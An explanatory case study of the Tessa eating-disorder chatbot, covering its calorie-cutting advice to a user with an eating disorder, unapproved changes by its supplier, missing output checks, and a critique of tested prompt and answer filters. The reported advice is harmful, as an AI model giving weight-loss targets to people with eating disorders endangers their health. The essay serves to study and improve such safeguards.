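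The first known warning came in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders association, sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa's advice that she choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". NEDA passed them on, and that wording soon disappeared from Tessa's replies. Rauws said the wording came from a script, not generative AI, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the design team, said her team never wrote it. If both are right, somebody had added scripts without the designers' approval. Rauws also described a second complaint, in early 2023, about an answer from the generative feature.

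In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Its reply was that she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, NEDA's communications chief called her account "a flat out lie", then deleted the comment after Maxwell sent screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline within 24 hours of receiving them.

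Thompson told VentureBeat that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages (about 25) had been "off messaging", after a surge of traffic from people trying to trick the chatbot. The danger to people who asked about their weight could have been much greater than this average. If 250 of the messages had concerned weight loss, and all 25 were among them, the rate for that group would have been 10%. Thompson said that even 0.1% was unacceptable for harmful messages. At the pace of the original reviewers, one person could have read all 25,000 in about 10 to 13 hours.

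### What an investigation of Tessa would find

Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, work from public reports to identify eight weaknesses, including poor control over changes, no final block on harmful answers, and no automatic way to shut the chatbot down. They treat Tessa as a purely scripted program, which contradicts Cass's own account of the generative feature, but most of the eight weaknesses would matter in either case. A barrier analysis might look like this:

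| Layer | Present? | Why it did not stop the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer validation | Partly | The designers had tested only the scripted version |
| Usage policy | Yes | NEDA's rules excluded weight-loss advice, but nothing applied them to each answer |
| Automated output check | Apparently not | Tessa's calorie targets reached Maxwell |
| User review | No | The advice went straight to the public |
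| Monitoring | Partly | Ostroff and Maxwell, who did not work for NEDA or Cass, found the harmful replies |

Based on this table, the obvious fix is a filter for calorie targets. Investigators using CAST would examine the relationship between NEDA and Cass. NEDA had told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script". If Thompson's account is right, this was no longer true and the charity didn't realise it. Cass apparently believed it already had permission for the upgrade. The contract and the emails about the upgrade would help show who was mistaken.

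NEDA was also under pressure. Its helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies could take six to 11 days, according to KFF Health News. The charity had decided to close the helpline and told volunteers it would move towards Tessa, though Thompson later denied the chatbot was a replacement. Closing the helpline would have removed the most natural place to send people the chatbot couldn't safely answer.

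Given these findings, a filter is not enough. The supplier should have to get written approval from an eating disorder specialist before it changes how the chatbot produces answers, and should repeat the hazard tests afterwards. After each complaint, somebody should search the transcripts for similar replies. In October 2022 the offending wording was gone soon after Ostroff complained, but Tessa was giving dieting advice again seven months later.

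### Testing the proposed safeguards

Reddy and Reddy built several filters for an eating disorders chatbot and tried them on 100 prompts written by a language model. Half of the prompts sought unsafe advice and half were harmless. The filters blocked these numbers of the 50 unsafe prompts:

| Safeguard | Blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Strict instructions to the model | 11 |
| Keyword filter on the prompt | 26 |
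| Language model that judges the prompt | 47 or 50 (the paper gives both figures) |
| Language model that judges the answer | 50 |
| One request in which the model answers and judges its own answer | 50 |

The last design took 20% longer than the unprotected chatbot, so the extra time would be a poor reason for having no filter. A simple rule against calorie figures would probably have blocked the advice Maxwell received. It would not have blocked the reply about the bag of chips, which contained no figures and none of the dieting terms the paper gives as examples for its keyword filter.

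The perfect scores are weak evidence that the filters are safe. With no misses in 50 prompts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. The same small model wrote the answers and judged them, so it may have overlooked its own typical mistakes. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 50 harmless prompts the filters wrongly blocked.

Reddy and Reddy tested only the filtering of prompts and answers. They did not test handing off to a person, remembering warning signs from earlier in a conversation, or returning to an earlier version. They also did not test control over the supplier's changes, which might have kept the generative feature from ever reaching users.

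A more convincing test would use real conversations and have specialists mark the harmful answers and count the harmless questions that the filters block. The count matters because someone trying to recover often uses the same words as someone trying to diet. For example, "I restrict when I'm anxious, how do I stop?" would trigger the keyword filter because "restrict" is on its list.
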